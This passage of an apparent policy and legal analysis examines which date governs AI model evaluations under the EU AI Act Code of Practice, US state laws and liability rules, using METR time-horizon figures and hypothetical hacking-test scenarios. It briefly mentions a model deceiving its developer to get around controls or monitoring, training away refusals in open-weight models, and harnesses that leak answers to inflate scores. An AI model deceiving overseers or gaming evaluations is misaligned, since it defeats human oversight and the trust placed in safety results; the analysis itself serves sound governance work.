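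With only 40 tasks, the provider also has to consider chance. The best way is to run both harnesses on the same tasks and look at those where they disagree. Suppose the new harness solves 12 tasks that the old one missed and fails 2 that the old one solved, so the total rises from 4 to 14. If both harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3 per cent of the time. If the new harness instead gains 3 tasks and loses 1, for a total of 6, a split at least that uneven would happen more than 60 per cent of the time. In that case, the provider should run each task more times until it can tell whether the rise is real, rather than accepting it or dismissing it as chance.

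A provider can calculate in advance how large an improvement would matter. Here, a method that multiplies scores by more than about 1.3 would use up the margin, and one that multiplies them by 2.5 would bring the model to the level of concern. When a paper appears, the provider can compare its reported gains on similar models with those two numbers and decide how urgently to run its own test. It should multiply the gains from successive methods if they can be combined. Two methods that each add 20 per cent would together raise the score by a factor of 1.44, which would use up the margin although neither would alone.

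The same test applies to levels expressed as time horizons. Suppose a provider had set its level of concern at 240 minutes and wanted the measured horizon to stay at or below 160. GPT-5 measured 138 minutes on METR's old tasks and 214 on the new ones, so the re-measurement would have put it over the limit and been material. METR's March correction would not have been material, because it lowered the horizons of recent models, and a lower score doesn't weaken the case for accepting a risk.

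GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. If the level of concern were 40 hours, the model would be well below it under METR's usual scoring rule and far above it under the other two. Even under the usual rule, the interval is 5 to 40 hours, which reaches that level. METR considered other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than choosing one estimate, and concluded that the model did not meet the critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. A provider facing such a disagreement should likewise look for evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed scoring rule.

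A lower score can still matter when the provider compares models. On METR's old tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57 per cent longer than the March 2023 version. On the new tasks, the difference was 3 per cent. A new method can close or open such a gap, which matters to a provider that exempts a model from some duties because it scores no higher than a safe reference model. If the new method puts the model's score above the reference model's, the exemption is at risk although neither model has changed.

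The test's main weakness is that providers set the limits it depends on. A provider that set a very high level of concern would rarely find a new method material. The Code requires providers to justify their levels and margins, and the AI Office can challenge them. But the Office may learn little about the checks themselves, because a provider that decides a new method is immaterial need not send an update. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies three obstacles to effective oversight, including limited insight into how providers monitor and respond to new biological risk findings, and methods and baselines that differ too much between providers for easy comparison. Including a short list of the methods a provider has considered and rejected in its next Model Report would help with both.

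Some risk levels are not expressed as numbers. If a panel of biologists judged that a model gives "no meaningful help" to an attacker, the provider can ask the same panel whether the new result would change its judgment.

### Open-weight models

Measure 7.6 makes no exception for open-weight models, although their providers can't recall downloaded copies. If testing with a new harness shows such a model is dangerous, the provider can stop distributing it, warn the companies that host copies, offer tools that help others reduce the risk, and decide differently about the next model.

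Re-evaluating an open-weight model often takes the provider less work than re-evaluating a closed one, because any university group can run the new harness on the parameters and publish the result. The provider may then only need to confirm what others have found, and will struggle to argue that it was unaware of the result.

A provider that releases a model's weights can do little afterwards, so it has to allow for future methods before release. Suppose better harnesses multiply an unchanged model's hacking score by 1.5 every year. If the level of concern is 25 per cent, a model that scores 10 per cent at release would reach it after about two years and three months. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can wait, retest and add safeguards in time. For an open-weight model, the margin between the score at release and the level of concern has to cover the whole period in which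 people might use the copies, which may have no end. On these figures, the provider should not release the weights unless it has good reason to think scores will level off or defenders will have caught up by then.

New methods can also be used as attacks. If researchers find a cheap way to train away a model's refusals, the provider of a closed model can block that kind of training on its own platform. But anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can apply the technique immediately, so the improvement in elicitation also helps people who want to misuse the model.

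Under Commitment 6, a signatory need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one openly downloadable model. That comparison depends on the evaluation method. If a new harness improves a closed model's results far more than the open model's, the closed model may no longer be the less capable one, and its provider would then have to apply the measures.

### Retired models

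The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the provider retires the model from the market. Once nobody can use a model, the provider usually has no reason to re-evaluate it, because it no longer has to justify making the model available. A provider that withdrew a model everywhere in 2027 therefore has no duty to re-evaluate it when a better hacking test appears in 2028.

A retired model still matters in three situations. The provider may continue to use it internally, and the Code covers use as well as sale. It may serve as the safe reference model for a newer one, and evidence that it was dangerous would remove the newer model's exemptions. Finally, the provider may still store the parameters. Signatories have to protect them from theft until they publish or securely delete them, and have to set their security goal in light of the model's capabilities. If a new method shows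 that the stored model is much better at hacking than anyone thought, the model is a more attractive target and its protection may be inadequate.

Deleting the parameters ends the security duty but makes any later test impossible. The chance to retest a model can disappear quickly. In its January update, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It had tested two others, an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview, on the new tasks before they were withdrawn. A provider that wants to keep using an old model as a reference should therefore keep a working copy, including the software needed to run it. If it can't test the old model with current methods, it has to allow a wider margin of uncertainty when comparing the newer model with it.

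The position is less clear when the provider of an open-weight model removes its own download page but other sites still offer copies. The Code's definition refers to the model's retirement from being made available on the market, without specifying by whom. A cautious provider would keep following new findings as long as the copies are in wide use.

### Studies with human participants

Repeating an automated benchmark takes computing power and some staff time, but repeating a human uplift study means recruiting and supervising hundreds of people again. A provider therefore needs to know whether it would learn anything from a repeat.

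In the uplift study described in the first section, 20 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the internet alone and 35 of 100 with the model as well. The uplift was 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 27. Suppose a new way of prompting might help people get more from the model. If the provider tested it on another 100 volunteers, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect only if at least 54 or so succeeded. A smaller but still dangerous improvement could easily go unnoticed, so the provider might spend months on a repeat and learn very little.

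The provider can often learn more by testing the model alone first. If the new prompts barely change the quality of the model's answers to the volunteers' questions, the old study is probably still appropriate. If they raise the share of correct answers from 30 to 60 per cent, the provider has good reason to run a new study or to treat the risk as higher without waiting for one.

Some improvements in method need no new participants. If researchers propose a better way to score the volunteers' plans, the provider can apply it to the plans it has kept, just as METR could apply three scoring rules to one set of runs. The provider may also be able to reuse the results of the group that worked without the model, but only for a while. By 2028, internet searches will probably return much better AI answers than in 2026, and volunteers will be more practised at using them, so comparing the new model's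 results with the old group's would exaggerate the model's contribution.

Human data also contain errors. METR measures how long people take on its tasks and estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. It had no measured human times for 26 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and relied on estimates. If a provider repeats a human study and gets a different result, it should first check whether a different group of people could explain the change.

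### Methods that nobody has reproduced

Under the criteria that Eder and colleagues propose, a method isn't yet state of the art if others can't verify it. It may still give a provider reasonable grounds to doubt an old result, because the Code doesn't require those grounds to come from a state-of-the-art method.

If the paper comes with code, the provider can try the method without waiting for peer review. One of the Code's lighter tests, run over two or three days, is enough to start. If the score barely changes, the provider can note this and keep watching for other groups' results. If the score triples, the provider has grounds to re-evaluate the model, whether or not anyone else has reproduced the paper.

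A sudden jump in a model's score isn't always a real gain in ability. A careless new harness might leave the answers where the model can find them, and the result would look like excellent elicitation. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to flag suspicious runs before it publishes a figure. A provider testing an unproven method should do the same, starting with the newly solved tasks, since those would change its decision.

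Papers without code are harder to act on. A researcher may claim to have a prompting technique that makes models far more useful for designing pathogens but withhold the details for safety reasons. The provider can ask the researcher to run the technique on its model or to share it confidentially, possibly through the AI Office. If the researcher refuses, the weight the claim deserves depends on the researcher's record, the evidence provided and the harm at stake. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. If the model is already close to its limit on biological weapons, the provider would be wise to tighten its safeguards while it investigates. If the model scores near zero on every related test, the provider can reasonably wait for a second group to confirm the result.

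## Dates set by US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Under all three, a company must publish a report by the day it releases a model, but it does not have to use state-of-the-art methods. The company's own safety policy mainly determines how recent its tests must be.

### California's SB 53

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one.

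Every frontier developer must report basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Only a "large frontier developer" must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois make the same distinction and set the threshold at $500 million of group revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a very capable model can meet the reporting duty in any of the three states without mentioning any tests.

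SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, but it does not directly order even these developers to evaluate a model. The framework must describe how they approach ten subjects, including how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and how they review those assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. If a developer's framework promises a hacking test before every release, the developer must run one, but the statute does not specify the test, the harness or the number of attempts.

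The statute refers developers to "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". These are closer to what the EU Code calls best practice than to what it calls the state of the art, because a method qualifies only once the industry agrees on it. The requirement is also weak, since a developer only has to describe how it approaches incorporating these standards and practices into its framework. For the report itself, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed best practices.

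SB 53 sets no maximum age for an assessment. If its own framework allows, a developer can release a model in November and summarise tests it ran in May. The best reading is that the date of the assessment governs, and that the framework in force that day is the standard. If that framework promises "state-of-the-art elicitation", the developer has committed itself to a standard that changes over time, and it is again open to dispute which date applies.

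A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If a developer changes its testing rules on 2 November 2026 and releases a model on 9 November, the transparency report is due that day, but the new framework isn't due until 2 December. For about three weeks, outsiders could compare the report only with the old rules.

The developer also decides what "substantially modified" means, because its framework must explain when a model has changed enough to require a new report. One company might count any new tool, while another might count only a new round of training. A better test published by someone else would not count under either definition, because it does not modify the model.

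SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except where a statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This exception depends on the circumstances when the statement was made, so an honest report does not become unlawful when a stronger harness appears. Repeating the old figure is riskier because it is a new statement made in different circumstances. For example, a developer might keep advertising a model's hacking score of 10 per cent after learning that a new harness raises it to 35 per cent. The developer can avoid this risk without retesting by no longer mentioning the score.

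### New York's RAISE Act

Readers of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act need the 2026 version because an amendment repealed and replaced the original article. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The official text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same wording as California's law for the release trigger and for the rule that large developers must review their frameworks "at least once per year". It also applies the same standard. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" it. A framework that says only "we follow industry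 best practice" would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

The amended Act, as printed by the New York State Assembly (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it in March 2027 therefore needs no report. If the company then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of further training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and it must publish a report by the day it releases the new version.

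Purely internal use is not deployment under the Act, so it does not trigger a transparency report. Large developers instead send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts. California and Illinois have similar rules. These summaries are the most frequent regular reports on risk assessments in these laws, and they could include newer results for a released model that the company also uses itself. But the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. New York's summaries are not public, because the Act exempts them from the state's freedom of information law.

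Developers must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a new test in 2028 shows that a model released in 2027 can deceive its developer in this way, the test result alone is not a reportable incident.

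The state office that runs the scheme may make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could use this power to require developers to publish the cut-off date for each evaluation and the version of the harness they used. A rule requiring new tests of released models would be harder to defend, because the examples in the provision all concern sharing information. Developers must also renew a disclosure statement every two years, but it covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

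### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's client note *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enrolled, starts the framework duty on 1 January 2028. Its paragraph on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it seems to apply from January 2027. For a year, large developers would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Most of them can probably use the framework they wrote for California.

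The trigger and the standard again match California's. Illinois also requires developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare a model's results at release with later ones.

The larger addition is the audit, for which a company must "annually retain" an independent third party from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes 500 million dollars in 2028 presumably becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty starts on 1 April. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

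The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the rules on frameworks, reports and related duties. The auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The section does not require the auditor to test any model. An auditor could find that a developer fully followed its framework even if the developer used a benchmark that is no longer trusted. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer need not adopt them.

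The word "annually" is also vague, because the Act does not set a date for the audit or define the period the audit covers. A developer that reads it as once per calendar year could hire an auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, 23 months apart. The text does not rule this out, though the Attorney General might object.

The audit may still help a court that looks back. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The report includes the audit's methodology and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so it can show what an independent expert knew about the developer's process in a particular year.

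### Reviewing a framework and retesting a model

All three states require a company to review its framework every year, but the company can do this without running any model. New York and Illinois define the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. In the review, the company rereads those protocols and updates them "as appropriate".

Suppose a large developer releases a model in California on 30 November 2026 after it solves 4 of 40 hacking tasks. In May 2027 a research group publishes a harness that triples the scores of similar models. At its review in December 2027, the developer adopts the harness for all models released from 2028 and publishes the change with a justification. It has then met its review duty in full without anyone retesting the 2026 model. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the new harness would have given a signatory a reason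 in May 2027 to check whether its old result still held.

A framework can create a duty to retest, because it covers all of the developer's frontier models, including released ones, and the developer must comply with it. If the December review had added "we retest every deployed model within 60 days of adopting a new harness", the developer would have had to retest the 2026 model, and the state could have enforced that promise. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

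The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, because only companies that commit to retesting risk a fine each time they are late. A company that removes a promise to retest must publish the change and justify it, which limits this incentive somewhat, but only for companies that have already made the promise.

### SB 813 and the date of an audit

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, concerns organisations that check AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described it as a framework for third-party assessments of AI safety risks (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law does not require any developer to undergo an assessment.

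California's Government Operations Agency must set out by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization". The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not make any legal benefit depend on holding a certificate on a particular date. Its one sentence on the effect of an audit provides that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

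The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier version that would have created a presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified the model and the certificate was in force on the date of the plaintiff's injury. The plaintiff could have rebutted the presumption. The certifying body would also have had to decertify models that no longer met its requirements.

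If a developer passed a check in March 2028 and the model caused harm in August 2030, the dropped proposal would have benefited the developer only if its certificate still stood when the harm occurred. The developer would therefore have had good reason to keep its evaluations current. Under the signed law, the March 2028 audit is relevant however old it is, and the injured person can argue that it was out of date. State negligence law determines how much weight an old audit deserves.

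The agency must review its criteria "regularly" and revise them to reflect, among other things, technological developments and emerging best practices. The law does not specify whether an audit must meet the standard in force on the day of the audit or a later one. The day of the audit is the more natural reading because the wording refers to an audit that has been performed.

### Federal attempts to displace these laws

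As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced any of these laws. The main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". The order does not itself suspend any state law, so a developer that stopped publishing reports because of it would take a considerable risk. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement arguing that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws, but has so far only asked for comments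 on it.

Congress could change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about risk. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed in November to turn this into "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

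Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which of two timetables protects people better. For example, they might have to compare Illinois' yearly audit of paperwork with a federal test of the models themselves every two years. The original bill also has a timing problem. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator who objects to a three-year preemption clause because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

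Federal rules could also replace some state duties with the states' consent. Illinois must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet its conditions, including independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A developer that opts in and follows the designated rules counts as complying with the Illinois Act, and the federal dates would replace the state's. New York allows this only for incident reports.

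The table compares the four state laws. None of them requires a developer to retest a released model that has not changed.

| Law | Trigger | Yardstick | Governing date | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer's own framework, which addresses standards and industry-consensus best practices | Not stated; probably the day of the assessment | Framework: yearly |
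| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same, but the framework must be detailed | Not stated; probably the day of the assessment | Framework: yearly |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 1 January 2028) | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | Same as California; general auditing standards for the audit | Not stated; probably the day of the assessment | Framework and audit: yearly |
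| California SB 813 | None; audits are voluntary | Standards that the state agency identifies | Not stated; probably the day of the audit | Agency criteria: "regularly" |

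## Which date a court uses after an incident

An unchanged model can pass its evaluation and later be used to cause harm. Suppose the provider of the invented model that solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks tests it in December 2026, releases it in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. In June 2027 a university group publishes the harness with which the same model solves 14 tasks. In August criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient suffers a lasting injury because treatment comes too late.

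Three proceedings can follow an incident, and the governing date differs among them. The Commission can fine the provider under the AI Act. The patient can sue for negligence, which requires proving that the provider was careless, or under product liability law, which compensates people injured by defective products without proof of carelessness.

### Fines under Article 101

The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the provision as it stood in July 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the relevant rules of the Act, mishandles a request for information, fails to carry out a measure the Commission requested, or refuses access to a model, but only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The Act doesn't define negligence.

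The closest guidance comes from data protection law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a German property company contested a fine of more than 14 million euros for keeping tenants' data too long. Pingen (2024), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*, reports that the Court of Justice ruled on 5 December 2023 that only intentional or negligent infringements can be fined. According to SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR*, an infringement counts as intentional or negligent if the company "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct".

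If the Court reads Article 101 the same way, the Commission has to look at what the provider could have known each time it acted or failed to act. In December 2026 the provider could not have known about a harness that appeared the following June, so its release test was not negligent. From June onwards, the relevant conduct is the provider's continued reliance on the old score. If it read the paper in June and had done nothing by August, it can't plead ignorance.

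If the harness had come out in November 2026, the release test itself might have been inadequate. A provider that followed the literature would have seen the paper, and fault would depend on whether its team could have made the harness work before January.

The provider would have a weak defence if it argued that it honestly believed the law fixed the state of the art earlier, for example at the end of training. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't escape a fine because its lawyers had wrongly told it that its conduct was lawful. Even so, a landlord who keeps old files breaks a much clearer rule than a provider who picks the wrong governing date, so the Commission would have more trouble showing that the provider could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful.

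The date also affects the size of the fine, because the Commission must consider how long the infringement lasted. An infringement based on a negligent release test would run from January to August, about seven months, while one based on a failure to react to the new harness would last two months at most.

Other measures don't depend on fault. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures in urgent cases on a preliminary finding of infringement, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A provider cleared in 2027 could therefore face new proceedings in 2028, but the Commission would still have to judge any fault by what the provider could have known at the time. Before any fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary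 findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Negligence and the knowledge of the time

English judges settled in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) that a court should judge conduct by what was known at the time of the incident. In October 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which the trial judge found had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Medical writers first warned of this danger in 1951. The Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims, and Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning would have been negligent.

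A provider in that hospital's position would win on its release test, but if it ignored the June paper, it would be in the position of a hospital after 1951.

Employers' liability cases show how a court finds the date on which ignorance stops being an excuse. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the judge said that where knowledge is developing, an employer must keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers had lost their hearing over decades of noisy work, and the industry had long known about the problem and done nothing. The judge chose 1963 because the government published a pamphlet on noise at work that year and suitable ear protection was available. The workers received compensation only for the damage after that date.

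An official, dated publication made the judge's task much easier in *Thompson*. The register of state-of-the-art methods that The Future Society recommends could do the same in a case about an AI model, even though the AI Office would keep it for regulatory purposes.

Providers can't rely on one another's inaction either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off the east coast in 1928. The tugs had no working radio receivers, while other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Kierans and colleagues explain that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

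A method that is public but that no provider has adopted may already be state of the art under the Code. *The T.J. Hooper* allows an American court to reach a similar result without the Code, since a defendant can't win merely by showing that its competitors tested the same way. But the radio sets in that case were cheap, reliable and on sale, and a week-old harness may be none of these.

Hand later expressed this reasoning as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an extra hacking evaluation costs 300,000 euros and a serious attack would cause a loss of 1 billion euros. Before June, the provider can reasonably estimate that the evaluation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing such an attack. P × L is then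 100,000 euros, and skipping the evaluation is reasonable. Once the paper shows that similar models score three times as high, the provider might have to raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000. P × L would then be 1 million euros, and skipping the evaluation would be negligent.

The date affects the formula through P, which a court must set at the figure a careful provider would have used at the time. By the trial, everyone knows the attack happened, and judges who know an outcome tend to find it more foreseeable than it was.

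Negligence law in Europe remains largely national. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. Italy has acted alone. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut. The presumption helps the patient link the model to the injury, but a court would still need a date for judging the provider's care.

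### The development risk defence

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a producer is liable for a defective product however carefully it tested. Knowledge matters mainly through the development risk defence. The producer escapes liability if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

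The Court of Justice explained the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in May 1997. The British statute referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The Commission argued that this wording turned an objective test into one of reasonable conduct, and so reintroduced negligence. The Court agreed that the test is objective. It is based on the most advanced knowledge at the time, in any industry, and a producer cannot plead that it or its competitors did not know. But the knowledge must have been accessible. The Court nevertheless dismissed the action, because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the statute wrongly.

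The Court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. A European producer could not fairly be expected to find that work, unlike an English-language paper by an American university researcher. Tesauro also thought that an isolated opinion could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if most experts disagreed.

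Most AI evaluation research falls on the American side of that comparison. A paper that a university group posts free in English is probably accessible within days. Product liability is therefore stricter than the verification test that Eder and colleagues propose. A harness posted two weeks before a model's release might be too new for the AI Office to expect its use, but still defeat the provider's defence in a civil court.

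The provider may also lose the defence because it knew of the general risk. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court ruled for patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period it had no test to detect the virus in a particular bag. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so it did not apply.

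A lawyer for the injured patient could argue that every frontier provider knows its tests miss some hacking ability, since the Code requires a safety margin for that reason. The provider would answer that if this general knowledge defeated the defence, no AI developer could ever use it. Both arguments have merit. The defence looks strongest for a kind of danger nobody had thought of, and weakest for an ability that the provider was already testing for but underestimated.

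### Directive 2024/2853

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 Directive, originally covered products released after 9 December 2026. The 1985 Directive continued to cover products released before that date, and neither covered products released on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to 8 December, so the new rules cover products released from 9 December onwards.

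Software is now expressly a product, even if customers only access it through the cloud. The recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) add that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

The model released in January 2027 therefore falls under the new Directive. The model from the earlier sections, released on 30 November 2026, misses it by nine days. If its provider later modifies it substantially, the law treats it as a new product and the new rules can apply. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. If they don't, a change counts when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also raises the risk. Two months of further training that tripled a hacking score could well qualify, though under the Commission's AI Act guidelines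 the result would still count as the same model.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The injured patient could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its network. The Directive would not cover much of the loss from a large cyber-attack.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(e), courts must consider the moment of release or, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product afterwards, the moment when it "left the control of the manufacturer". The old Directive referred only to when the producer put the product into circulation.

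A model that the provider still hosts has not yet left the provider's control. A court that reads the rule literally might therefore judge the model by expectations on the day of the trial. The day of the injury is a better limit, since a person injured in August 2027 could not have been entitled to the safety standards of 2030. Article 7(2) lists the moment when a product leaves the manufacturer's control as one of several circumstances, so a court may give it more or less weight.

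Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that someone has released a better one, including an update. If the provider launches a successor with stronger safeguards in July 2027, the patient can't win by pointing to the successor alone, but could still use it as evidence that safer designs were feasible.

Article 7(3) doesn't directly cover the June harness, because the harness is a better evaluation method, not a better product. Publishing the harness doesn't by itself make the model defective. The harness may reveal that the model was always unsafe, or make it unsafe by letting criminals use an ability they couldn't reach before. In either case the court has to judge the model's safety, and an excellent evaluation doesn't prove that the model was safe.

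Article 11(1)(c) gives a defence to a manufacturer that shows the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defence where the cause is software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, so a provider that hosts its own model will rarely benefit from the defence. According to the recitals, the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that leaves out a necessary one may be liable for the harm.

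Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development risk defence. A manufacturer must now prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

The answer depends on how a court reads the word "or". The provider could argue that "or" lets it choose which time applies, and that it is enough that nobody could have discovered the defect in January. The patient would reply that the provider controlled the model throughout, and that the June paper made the defect discoverable two months before the attack. Courts will probably adopt the patient's reading, because Recital 52 mentions only the period of control and the rest of the Directive repeatedly extends responsibility for as long as control lasts.

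Even that reading goes too far if taken literally. If the attack had happened in April, the defect would have become discoverable after the injury but while the provider still had control. A provider can't use later knowledge to prevent harm, so a sensible court would consider only what was discoverable by the day of the injury.

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can presume a defect or a link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. They must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence under a court order, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

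If Article 55 of the AI Act is such a requirement, a provider that used outdated tests at release would face a presumption against it in the civil case, and the civil court would also have to decide which date governs the regulatory duty. It is uncertain whether Article 55 qualifies, because it regulates what the provider does, whereas the Directive refers to a product that doesn't comply. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation, which is a feature of the product itself.

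Claims normally expire ten years after release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. For the January 2027 model, the ordinary limit is January 2037, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified version. According to the recitals, the limit exists because products age and safety standards rise.

### Control of hosted models and open weights

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else. It also has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to changes to the product. A provider that hosts a model meets this definition until it retires the model, and the time-related rules above apply in full.

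Openly released weights are much harder to classify because the provider can't change copies that users have downloaded. If "supply" means delivering an update to the product in use, control ends with the download, and the court uses the state of knowledge on that day. But the provider can still publish a corrected version on the same page, and the definition requires only the ability to supply an update and doesn't mention installation. On this reading, control could last for years. The manufacturer would still have some protection, because the recitals exclude liability for a missing safety update when its installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example when an owner ignores the update.

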